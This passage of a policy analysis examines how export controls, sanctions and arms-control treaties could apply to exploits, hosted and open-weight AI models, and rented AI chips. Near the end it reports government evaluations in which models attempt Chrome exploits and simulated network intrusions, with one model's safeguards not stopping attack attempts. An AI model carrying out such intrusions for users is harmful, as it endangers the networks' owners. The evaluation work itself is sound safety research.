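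The decision to charge theft is weak evidence of whether the exploits needed an export license. Prosecutors have not explained it publicly, but a theft case has practical advantages. They had to prove that Williams stole valuable secrets, but did not have to show which control list, if any, covered them. An export case would probably have required an official classification, and perhaps a public argument about tools that allied intelligence agencies rely on. The defense had already told the court that the exploits were unclassified "commercial products". Prosecutors also gave up little potential punishment, since each theft count carried up to 10 years, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and the two together matched the 20-year maximum for one violation of the Arms Export Control Act.

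The contracts also promised Williams periodic payments for "follow-on support". If any of the components was a defense article, helping the broker use it would look much like a defense service. But Williams was living in the United States on a visa, and State's letter to Baier describes the duty to get approval for services as falling on US persons. A prosecutor might have found it simpler to charge him with exporting the component without a license. Nobody brought either charge, so both questions remain open.

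The case shows the limits of trade-secret law, which applied because Williams took the exploits from their owner. If Trenchant had decided to sell them to a foreign broker, there would have been no theft, and the government would have needed export controls or sanctions to stop the sale. The two American companies that sold exploits for KARMA owned what they sold, and neither was a defendant in the case against Baier, Adams and Gericke.

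### The proposal to cover intelligence work directly

In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed controlling some help to foreign governments even when it involves no defense article. One new U.S. Munitions List entry would cover paid assistance that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities" of a foreign government, unit or force, or of anyone acting for it. Another would cover help, paid or unpaid, with organizing, training or running foreign military and paramilitary forces.

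The State Department defined payment broadly enough to include gifts, lodging and political favors. It wanted to leave out volunteers, such as hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine. Both entries would exclude translation and the teaching of general science. The intelligence entry would also exclude software maintenance and the IT services that any business needs.

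Under this text, prosecutors in the UAE case wouldn't have needed to show that the USML covered KARMA. They could have relied on the fact that Americans took money to help a foreign government spy. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls help for foreign intelligence "a murky area" under the present definition, and the trouble with the electromagnetic spectrum supports this.

Defense companies and industry groups told State that the proposal was too unclear and broad and would lengthen the wait for licenses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates ITAR Changes* (2025). State expected few new applications because most of the work it meant to cover already accompanies a licensed defense article. That forecast seems reasonable for a contractor like CyberPoint, but less so for a data-analysis company that has never dealt with the ITAR and sells to a foreign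 police intelligence unit.

The State Department planned to issue a final rule by September 2025 and then moved the target to December. It had proposed changes to the definition of "defense service" in 2011, 2013 and 2015, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The old three-part definition was still in force on June 8, 2026.

### Whether an AI agent's help is a defense service

The legal definition of a defense service doesn't mention AI, and the UAE case, probably the nearest precedent, ended without a ruling. Applying the definition to an AI agent is therefore a matter of interpretation rather than settled law.

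Suppose an officer in a foreign air force opens an ordinary account with an American AI company. The officer asks the company's agent to repair the canteen's ordering system, find out why a missile's guidance software keeps crashing, and break into a neighboring country's air defense radar and disable it.

The canteen job isn't a defense service because it involves no defense article and no military training. The missile job is one because the missile is on the USML and diagnosing its software is assistance in repairing it. The radar job is less obvious because the radar, assuming it is on the USML, is the target. In 2024 State proposed adding "disabling" and "degradation" to the activities in the definition, but said that the present text already includes them. On that view, an exploit that no control list covers can still be part of a defense service because of the machine it attacks. A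 court might disagree, since the present text mentions only destruction and demilitarization.

The next element is who provides the help. The agent can't hold a license or stand trial, so the candidates are people and companies. If an American contractor uses an agent to repair the missile software for a foreign client, the contractor is providing the service, much as it would be if it had used any other software tool. When the officer uses the agent directly, the best candidate is the AI company, which runs the model and charges the officer for it. The company could argue that "furnishing" assistance implies a decision to help a particular person with a particular task, and that none of its employees made one. This is a serious argument for a general product, but it would be much weaker if the company's engineers had configured the agent for the air force.

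The recipient must be a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. The officer clearly is one, but the company may see only an email address and a payment card. For military training, the recipient must also belong to a foreign unit or force. A novelist in Madrid who asks how armies plan ambushes doesn't meet that condition.

Knowledge matters most for punishment. A criminal violation of the Arms Export Control Act must be willful, which is why CyberPoint's warnings were so damaging to Baier and the others. In its civil charge against Baier, State alleged only that he provided the services without approval, and it treated his disregard for the rules as an aggravating factor. An AI company that never learned of the radar job would be unlikely to face criminal charges. If its staff reviewed the session and let it continue, its legal position would be far worse. A strict reading of the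 law could therefore discourage companies from monitoring their customers, unless State made clear that it would count good-faith monitoring in a company's favor.

Comparing an AI model with older kinds of help makes the uncertain cases easier to see:

| Help with a listed missile | Does the provider know the recipient and the task? | Is it a defense service? |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant repairs it for a foreign army | Yes | Yes, under the text |
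| A company sends a foreign buyer an unpublished repair manual | Usually | Yes, under the text, if the manual is technical data |
| A bookshop sells a published manual to a foreign reader | No | Probably not, though teaching a foreign unit from it can be (analysis) |
| A hosted model answers an unidentified foreign user | Often not | Unsettled, with a weak case for yes (analysis) |
| A provider sets up an agent to maintain a foreign army's missiles | Yes | Unsettled, with a strong case for yes (analysis) |

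A hosted model can work on a user's own problem, as a consultant does, and try another repair when one fails. But the provider supplies it much as a publisher supplies a manual, preparing one product for everybody without choosing what users ask. The law of defense services developed around people, who normally know whom they are helping and with what, so it had no need to separate what the help does for the user from how it is supplied.

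State's explanation of its 2024 proposal supports drawing the line at the provider's involvement. State wrote that merely exporting software is not a defense service, but that helping foreign persons develop their own training, or giving them the means to conduct it, is. A company that adapts a model into a tutor for a foreign army's missile crews would therefore be providing a defense service and need a license, but one that sells the same army standard accounts for drafting emails would not. The new intelligence entry, if State adopts it, would probably work the same way. Its exception for ordinary IT services would exempt the email accounts, but not an agent that a provider sets up to sort intercepted messages for a spy agency.

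Treating AI help as a service also avoids a difficulty with the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because the government wouldn't have to argue that a customer receives the model. But the approach suits contracts much better than open accounts. Under CyberPoint's agreements, the State Department knew the customer, approved the work in advance and set conditions. An AI company can seek the same approval before it deploys an agent for a foreign ministry, but not before each conversation with a user it doesn't know. The agent may have completed the work before the company realizes that the user is an air force officer.

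## Controlling the buyer and the use instead of the item

An end-user control requires a license for a sale because of who will receive the goods, and an end-use control requires one because of what the goods are for. Both can apply to items that aren't on any control list. For example, a California company sold brushes to two Chinese buyers. The brushes were classified as EAR99, meaning they weren't on the US Commerce Control List, and the sales needed a license only because the buyers were on the Entity List.

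This approach is attractive for exploits and AI models because officials don't have to decide whether a program is an attack tool or how capable a model is. They can let a bank's penetration tester buy a program and stop a secret police force from buying the same one.

Controls on the buyer work only if someone knows who the customer is and there is a sale, shipment or contract that the seller can refuse. For an end-use control, the seller must also know the purpose. The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a company can't escape the rules by not asking. The definition doesn't help much when a company asks, gets a plausible lie and has no reason to doubt it.

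### Blacklisting spyware companies

In November 2021 BIS added the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru to the Entity List. According to WorldECR's *Spyware and cyber companies added to BIS Entity List* (2021), BIS had evidence that they supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers. *U.S. blacklists Israeli hacking tool vendor NSO Group* (Bing, 2021) reports that BIS also listed a Russian and a Singaporean company for trafficking in tools for breaking into networks. Under BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), exports to any of the four face a presumption of denial, and no license exceptions are available.

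NSO sells from Israel, so its place on the U.S. Entity List mostly restricts what it can buy, not what it can sell. An American needs a license to sell NSO an unpublished exploit, even though BIS reads the intrusion-software entries as not covering exploits. The listing does little to stop a foreign broker from selling NSO an exploit developed without American technology. It may not stop NSO from renting servers either, since BIS has long held that renting out computing capacity is not an export.

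BIS added Intellexa and Cytrox, the companies behind the Predator spyware, to the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, an associate and several of the group's companies. Sanctions go further than the Entity List because they generally bar Americans from any dealings with the target, including paying it or buying from it.

The government has also reversed some of these measures. In October 2024 BIS took Sandvine, a Canadian company whose network equipment Egypt had used for surveillance and censorship, off its blacklist eight months after adding it. Sandvine had agreed to leave dozens of undemocratic countries, which is about the best result a blacklist can produce. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group.

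Regulators also have to update a blacklist as companies change their names and owners. Entity List entries include aliases to help exporters recognize listed companies, and Candiru had used at least four other names, including Grindavik Solutions and Saito Tech. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them*, a 2024 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced 435 companies, investors and people in the spyware market across 42 countries and found that vendors often changed identities and moved between jurisdictions. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the change six weeks later, initially for a year.

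Listing a company is also a political decision. The government can act quickly against a named buyer, but it is not required to act. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to Techdirt's *entity list* coverage, lawmakers asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick in September 2026 to list Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had described as a leading cyberespionage firm.

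### Europe's control on unlisted surveillance tools

Article 5 of the European Union's dual-use regulation controls exports of cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU control list. An exporter needs authorization if its national authority has told it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks show that the buyer intends such a use, the exporter must tell the authority, which decides whether to require authorization.

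Article 5 can apply to a buyer nobody has blacklisted, in any country outside the EU, but it still depends partly on what the item is. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through their data. A general AI model that a secret police force uses to sort intercepted messages was not specially designed for that, so Article 5 probably does not cover it. The article also relies on exporters to report evidence against their own sales.

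A license requirement doesn't mean that governments will refuse exports. In 2017, before Article 5 existed, journalists led by the Dutch outlet *De Correspondent* counted 317 licenses that EU states had granted for surveillance exports since 2014 and 14 they had refused. Some companies may never have applied because they expected a refusal, so the figures may understate the deterrent effect. But a state that wants the sale can approve it. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the sale of Predator to Madagascar.

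### Computing power for rent

For AI, the most ambitious control of this kind applies to chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, equipped data centers around Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and rented their computing power to large technology companies in China. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), export controls did not bar data centers from doing this.

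A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 added § 744.24 to the EAR and formally removed ECCN 4E091. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Because the rule depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered, the data center can be anywhere, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

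BIS set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, that many chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in ECCN 4E091. A customer just below the threshold could therefore do useful work but would struggle to train a very large model.

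### One order of chips

A US supplier might sell 1,000 H100s to a Norwegian company that plans to put them in a data center near Oslo and rent them all to a software firm in Paris.

The supplier first confirms that § 744.24 covers the chips. They would stay covered even if a foreign manufacturer built them into its own servers. Exporting these chips to Norway does not by itself require a license, so whether this sale needs one depends on the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership. The supplier asks the Norwegian company who will use the chips, looks into the Paris firm's owners and finds that its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

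The order amounts to 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold. The one remaining exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Paris firm wants to train language models, so the exemption doesn't apply and the supplier has to seek a license.

BIS will review the application case by case, which is more lenient than its policy for selling some advanced chips directly. Under an earlier chip rule in the Federal Register, sales to a company with a Chinese parent face a presumption of denial, even if the company is outside China.

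Changing one fact at a time can change the result:

| Change to the order | Is a license needed? |
|---|---|
| The Paris firm's ultimate parent is in Germany | No |
| The Paris firm rents 500 chips, and no other customer has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | No, because 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| It rents 500 chips near Oslo and 500 at a linked data center in Sweden | Yes, because linked sites count together |
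| It uses the chips only to recommend products in an online shop | No, because of the exemption |
| The Norwegian company builds the data center in Malaysia | Yes, whoever the customers are |

The last result comes from a separate part of the rule, which requires a license for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed.

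The duty continues after delivery. If the Norwegian company bought the chips for local universities and signed a contract with the Paris firm a year later, it would need its own license before starting the new service. Data centers that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements open to dispute.

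The recommender exemption will be hard to police. BIS sensibly exempts these systems because they don't pose the same threat to national security, but a customer can train a recommender one day and a language model the next on the same chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using signals such as power consumption and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A data center would also need to distinguish recommender training from other AI training, which is a finer distinction than the one in those tests.

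### Why the rule goes through the chip

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. To do this, BIS put its condition on the chip, which has a manufacturer, a buyer and a delivery address. Declaring that renting computing power to a Chinese company is an export would have been the most direct way, but only data crosses the border in a rental, and BIS had told companies since 2009 that the service was outside the EAR.

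This method covers even the Norwegian company that changes customers. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can be "transferred" without moving.

Ansari explains why governments keep returning to hardware. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can also restrict access to advanced chips and measure computing power in operations. A copied file of model weights can't be detected, restricted or measured in these ways.

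The method seems to leave a gap inside the United States. If an American cloud company buys chips for a data center in Virginia and rents them to the same Paris firm, the chips stay in the country, so § 744.24 has no export or foreign transfer to control. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over such rentals.

The rule could also affect AI models hosted in data centers abroad. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and BIS mentions running models as well as training them. A Chinese company that sent enough questions to a model hosted near Oslo might exceed the threshold without renting any chips. Only an enormous customer would send that many, though, so the rule would not stop an intelligence officer from using the model to produce one exploit.

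### Whether export controls need a physical chokepoint

The think tank R Street drew a broad conclusion from the June 2026 order against Anthropic: "Export controls can only function where physical chokepoints exist." Officials can track goods by serial number, assess the security of a warehouse and visit the buyer. A hosted model has no inventory to count, and its users sign up with an email address and can hide their location with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. An American user can also forward the model's answers to anyone.

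BIS's decision to regulate remote computing through chips supports this argument. But physical goods get past controls too. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how hard the chips are to track. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed had $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

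Ansari points out that chip controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use the chips after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Officials also have to be willing to act. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed while the Commerce Department stood in the way.

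Some controls on software have had immediate effects. In May 2025 BIS sent letters requiring licenses for exports of chip-design software to China. Synopsys, one of the main suppliers, stopped its sales there and suspended its financial forecasts until BIS withdrew the requirement in early July. Customers depend on the supplier for license keys, updates and technical support, which the supplier can withhold even after delivering the software.

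R Street's example also counts against its claim, since Anthropic turned off both models within hours of receiving the order. The order worked because one company ran the models and the US could penalize it. A control works only if someone can refuse the customer and the government can punish them for not refusing. The provider of a hosted model can meet both conditions, just as a chip supplier can.

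R Street is right that the order was crude, because Anthropic had no reliable way to block only foreign users. This is a serious objection to an order based on nationality, but a weaker one to a rule requiring a provider to close a particular account once the provider has evidence that a foreign military is using it.

### Customers these controls miss

A person who downloads an open-weight model may leave only a network address. The developer doesn't approve the download, so there is no sale to refuse. BIS's end-use and end-user controls apply to exports of items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not subject to it. Putting a foreign intelligence agency on the Entity List would not stop it from downloading the file.

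Resold accounts are a different problem because the provider has a customer, but someone else is using the model. A reseller in Singapore could open a hundred accounts in the names of local employees and sell the passwords in a country where the provider refuses to do business. The account holders would pass identity checks. To detect the resale, the provider would have to notice that the accounts are used in similar ways, or that one account is in use around the clock.

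Ansari notes that a customer rejected by one computing provider can also split its work among several. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated data centers without putting either one above the threshold. The work would be less efficient because the two sites would not share a fast network, but this hardly matters for many tasks, such as running copies of a finished model.

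Customers may also change their purpose, or lie about it from the start. Spyware makers typically say they sell to governments for fighting crime and terrorism, but a police force that buys the product for that lawful purpose can later use it on a journalist. A seller who can't see the system's targets after delivery may never find out. A developer that sends model weights to a foreign customer is in much the same position, because the customer can retrain the model in private.

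The provider of a hosted model can see every request and close a customer's account the same day. Few arms exporters have had that much information about how customers use their products. But to benefit from it, the provider must examine what its customers type, including the great majority who are doing nothing wrong.

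## Why states struggle to agree on common limits

Export controls work better when several countries share them, because a customer turned away by an American company can look for a supplier abroad. For weapons, governments have signed treaties that limit their own arsenals and have coordinated their export control lists through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Treaties are hard to extend to exploits and AI models because nobody can check compliance. Wassenaar doesn't need inspectors, but any of its 42 members can block a new entry on its control lists.

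### What treaties count

Many arms-control treaties set a number and define what counts toward it. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 battle tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

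New START inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned the number but little about the design.

Limits on nuclear missiles worked because a nuclear missile is hard to mistake for anything civilian, and because counting its warheads reveals few other secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) build a general theory on these two conditions. They call the first distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The second depends on integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon also sees much that is unrelated to it.

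They graded 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and compared the grades with the history of negotiations:

| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: almost no agreements |

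A technology can become easier to limit when its military and civilian versions become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

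Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that information disclosed during inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

The theory explains these cases well, but it relies on the researchers' own high-or-low grades. They also treat all cyber weapons since 1969 as a single case, which is coarse. A program like Stuxnet is hard to find, but easy to tell from a bank's testing tool once someone has a copy.

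### Inspecting an exploit or a model

Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 100 exploits each for industrial control systems. If one declares 100, an inspector can't tell whether it has another 50 hidden on a disk. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, point out that people can write malicious software almost anywhere, so real verification would require a government to open all its networks to foreigners.

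States could verify compliance by spying on each other's networks, but this is more dangerous than photographing missile silos from space. A government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

Inspection may ruin even the 100 declared exploits, because an inspector who sees one can copy it or report the flaw to the vendor. A missile, by contrast, still works after an inspector has counted it. This problem differs from Vaynman and Volpe's main worry, that inspecting one thing will reveal secrets about others.

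Model weights are also hard to inspect. The same file may draft letters and write exploits, so an inspector learns little without running it, but a country that hands over the file has given the model away. Inspectors could instead test the model on the host country's computers. They would learn what that copy can do, but they couldn't rule out a more dangerous version elsewhere.

Proposals for AI treaties are usually based on the computing power used in training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a set number of operations. It would combine a registry of chips, checks on buyers and limits built into the hardware. They cite the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement as models, and accept that experts would have to keep revising the threshold.

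In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a more modest deal, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A big data center is visible, but to check a declared run, a monitor might ask about chip stocks, network traffic and the training work itself. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

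Daley worries most that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the deal in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. In 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

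Chips that can prove how they have been used, without revealing the details, might make agreement easier. Daley calls it conjecture whether such methods would hold up against a hostile state. Computing power is still the best thing to count, but counting it does not control copies of a finished model.

### Obstacles besides inspection

Borghard and Lonergan also argue that countries need a rough idea of each other's strength before they can agree on a balance, and that a stock of exploits is a poor measure of it. A tank is useful against many targets, whereas an exploit may work against only one version of one product. They think a country's technical skill might be easier to measure, but see no practical way to limit it.

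AI makes cyber capabilities slightly easier to compare. Testers can run several models through the same simulated attack, which nobody could do with a foreign army's hackers. But they can only test models they have access to, and a government would be reluctant to hand over its secret ones.

The second obstacle is that negotiators can't predict what the next technique will do. Nuclear weapons took years to develop, often in view of foreign intelligence agencies, so governments had time to adjust. A treaty on hacking tools could be out of date before anyone signs it. The third obstacle is enforcement. Other states may discover a violation long after it happened, and then have to show the treaty's other members who did it. If the violation damaged only data, they also have to decide what punishment is proportionate.

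States have discussed limits on cyber weapons, but they have mostly agreed only on rules of conduct. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons in 1996. Russia then repeatedly proposed disarmament treaties at the United Nations, and the United States opposed them. A 2015 deal between the United States and China was meant to reduce industrial espionage. In 2021, UN members accepted nonbinding norms on state-sponsored attacks, with no provision for verification.

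*Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* argues that the history of arms control suggests none of these obstacles is insurmountable. That is plausible for rules on how states use cyber weapons, but much less so for limits on owning them, because nearly all the successful treaties on possession covered things that someone could find and recognize.

### Banning a purpose instead of a list

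The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, along with equipment for using them as weapons. Because it does not list specific germs or set numerical limits, it also covers germs created after it was written.

Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, as Daley notes, and the building that houses it may be full of trade secrets. The convention has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons program for years after joining. Negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001, partly because of the technology and partly because governments disagreed about commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls.

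The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons, whether or not its schedules list them, and uses the schedules to identify specific chemicals for inspectors to check.

A similar ban for software might forbid programs that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It would clearly cover Stuxnet's payload, and it would allow a bank's penetration-testing program. The main dispute would be over spying tools. Governments that regard their own espionage as legitimate would insist on an exception, but an exploit that lets a spy into a power company's network also lets in a saboteur.

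Quantity would not help states tell peaceful from hostile possession of an exploit, because an attacker needs only one copy. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a vaccine laboratory can justify holding a few grams of anthrax but not a tonne.

A purpose-based ban on AI would have the same weakness as the "specially designed" test. It could cover a model trained to guide a prohibited weapon, but not a general-purpose model that writes exploits.

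A ban on certain uses is more promising. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* describes work by the researcher Helene Pleil and her colleagues, who suggest defining and punishing the use of cyber tools rather than restricting the tools themselves. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar suggestion for AI. States could ban attacks on hospitals, for example, without inspecting anyone's computers beforehand. But they would learn of a violation only after the damage, and would still have to establish who was responsible. Such a rule also would not help a licensing officer decide which programs can be exported.

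In *Confidence Building Measures*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) recommend that rivals who can't agree on common limits take steps short of arms control to reassure each other and prevent accidental conflict.

### How Wassenaar decides

Export-control groups avoid the inspection problem because each government polices its own exporters. Wassenaar members don't have to show each other their networks or laboratories, but they must agree on the wording of every entry on the control lists. A member proposes a change, technical experts negotiate it in Vienna, and the yearly plenary adopts it if nobody objects. Members tell each other about some license refusals, but one may approve a sale that another has refused. China doesn't belong to the group, and neither does Israel, the home of NSO Group, although Israel applies the lists voluntarily.

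Consensus was slow even when relations were better. Members took four years to correct the 2013 intrusion-software entry. After Russia, a member since the group began in 1996, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most other members wanted to keep advanced technology away from it, but it kept its veto over the lists that define that technology. Members still make small technical revisions, but Western governments say Russia has blocked more important ones. Expelling Russia would also require consensus.

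Like-minded countries have therefore adopted matching controls outside the group. Spain, Britain, France, Canada and others introduced national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment in 2023 and 2024. Several used the same threshold of 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which suggests they had agreed on the text beforehand. The United States followed in September 2024 with a license exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The EU added many of these items to its common list in an update that took effect in November 2025.

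A coalition of willing states can act faster by not waiting for Russia to agree, and this approach works for quantum computers because few countries can make them. But its members still have to agree on what to control. The EU's update to its dual-use control list covers some advanced computing chips but adds no entry for AI models or exploits, and there is no sign that Wassenaar agreed on one in 2025 or 2026. The United States briefly controlled model weights on its own under ECCN 4E091, but no partner is known to have copied that entry.

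### China's draft list

China went further on paper on October 16, 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

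The Chinese drafters faced the same choices as American officials and made some of them differently:

| Situation | China's draft | US rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company deploys a restricted model on servers abroad | Covered | No entry for general models since the removal of 4E091 |
| A foreigner uses a hosted model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered | Unsettled; the June 2026 order treated access as an export |
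| Technology is already public through papers or open-source releases | Exempt | Generally exempt |
| A company exports listed technology as open source | Simplified licensing | No license needed to publish model weights |

China's treatment of hosted models is clearer. A Chinese company can sell a model's answers to foreigners without asking whether each answer is an export, and the weights stay in China, where the government can reach them. But foreign competitors can still distill the model.

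If the final rules require approval, even through simplified licensing, before a company first releases a listed model's weights, the Chinese government will have a power over open releases that the US government currently lacks. It could use that power to slow the supply of Chinese models to the rest of the world, or it could approve nearly everything and leave the supply unchanged.

### What anyone can already download

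Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), foreign availability exists when buyers can get an item of comparable quality from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. For thermal cameras, officials have to ask how many a foreign factory can produce. A single file of published weights can supply everyone who wants an AI model, so officials only have to judge whether the foreign model is as good.

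In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3. The model was made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release the weights that month. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

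ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web pages' code. For each flaw, the stages are reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and changing its memory, taking control of it, and running any code the model likes. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, so its score reflects partial progress. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

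The testers also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full intrusion requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the intrusion once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers had switched off their outer safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have encountered. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

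The July results already seem out of date. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new simulated networks, Moonshot's next model had matched Mythos 5, one of the two Anthropic models in the June order. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Each successful attack cost about $42. The differences in success rate mean little with so few attempts, but they give no reason to think the Chinese model is worse.

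Neither model broke into AISI's hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models have. The networks also had no human defenders, so the tests don't show that either model could get into a well-defended company.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. If the June order had remained in force, it would have kept this level of ability, as these tests measure it, from foreign hackers for about five months. That fits the broader trend, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap is similar outside hacking. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

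A lag this short is a problem for any fixed list. Wassenaar revises its lists once a year. If members agreed one December to control models above a certain level of hacking ability, anyone might be able to download such a model before the members met again.

### What a delay is worth

Delay can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A software company could use such a model in June to find flaws in its product, fix them over the summer and send customers the update by November. An attacker who then downloads an equally capable model would find fewer flaws left.

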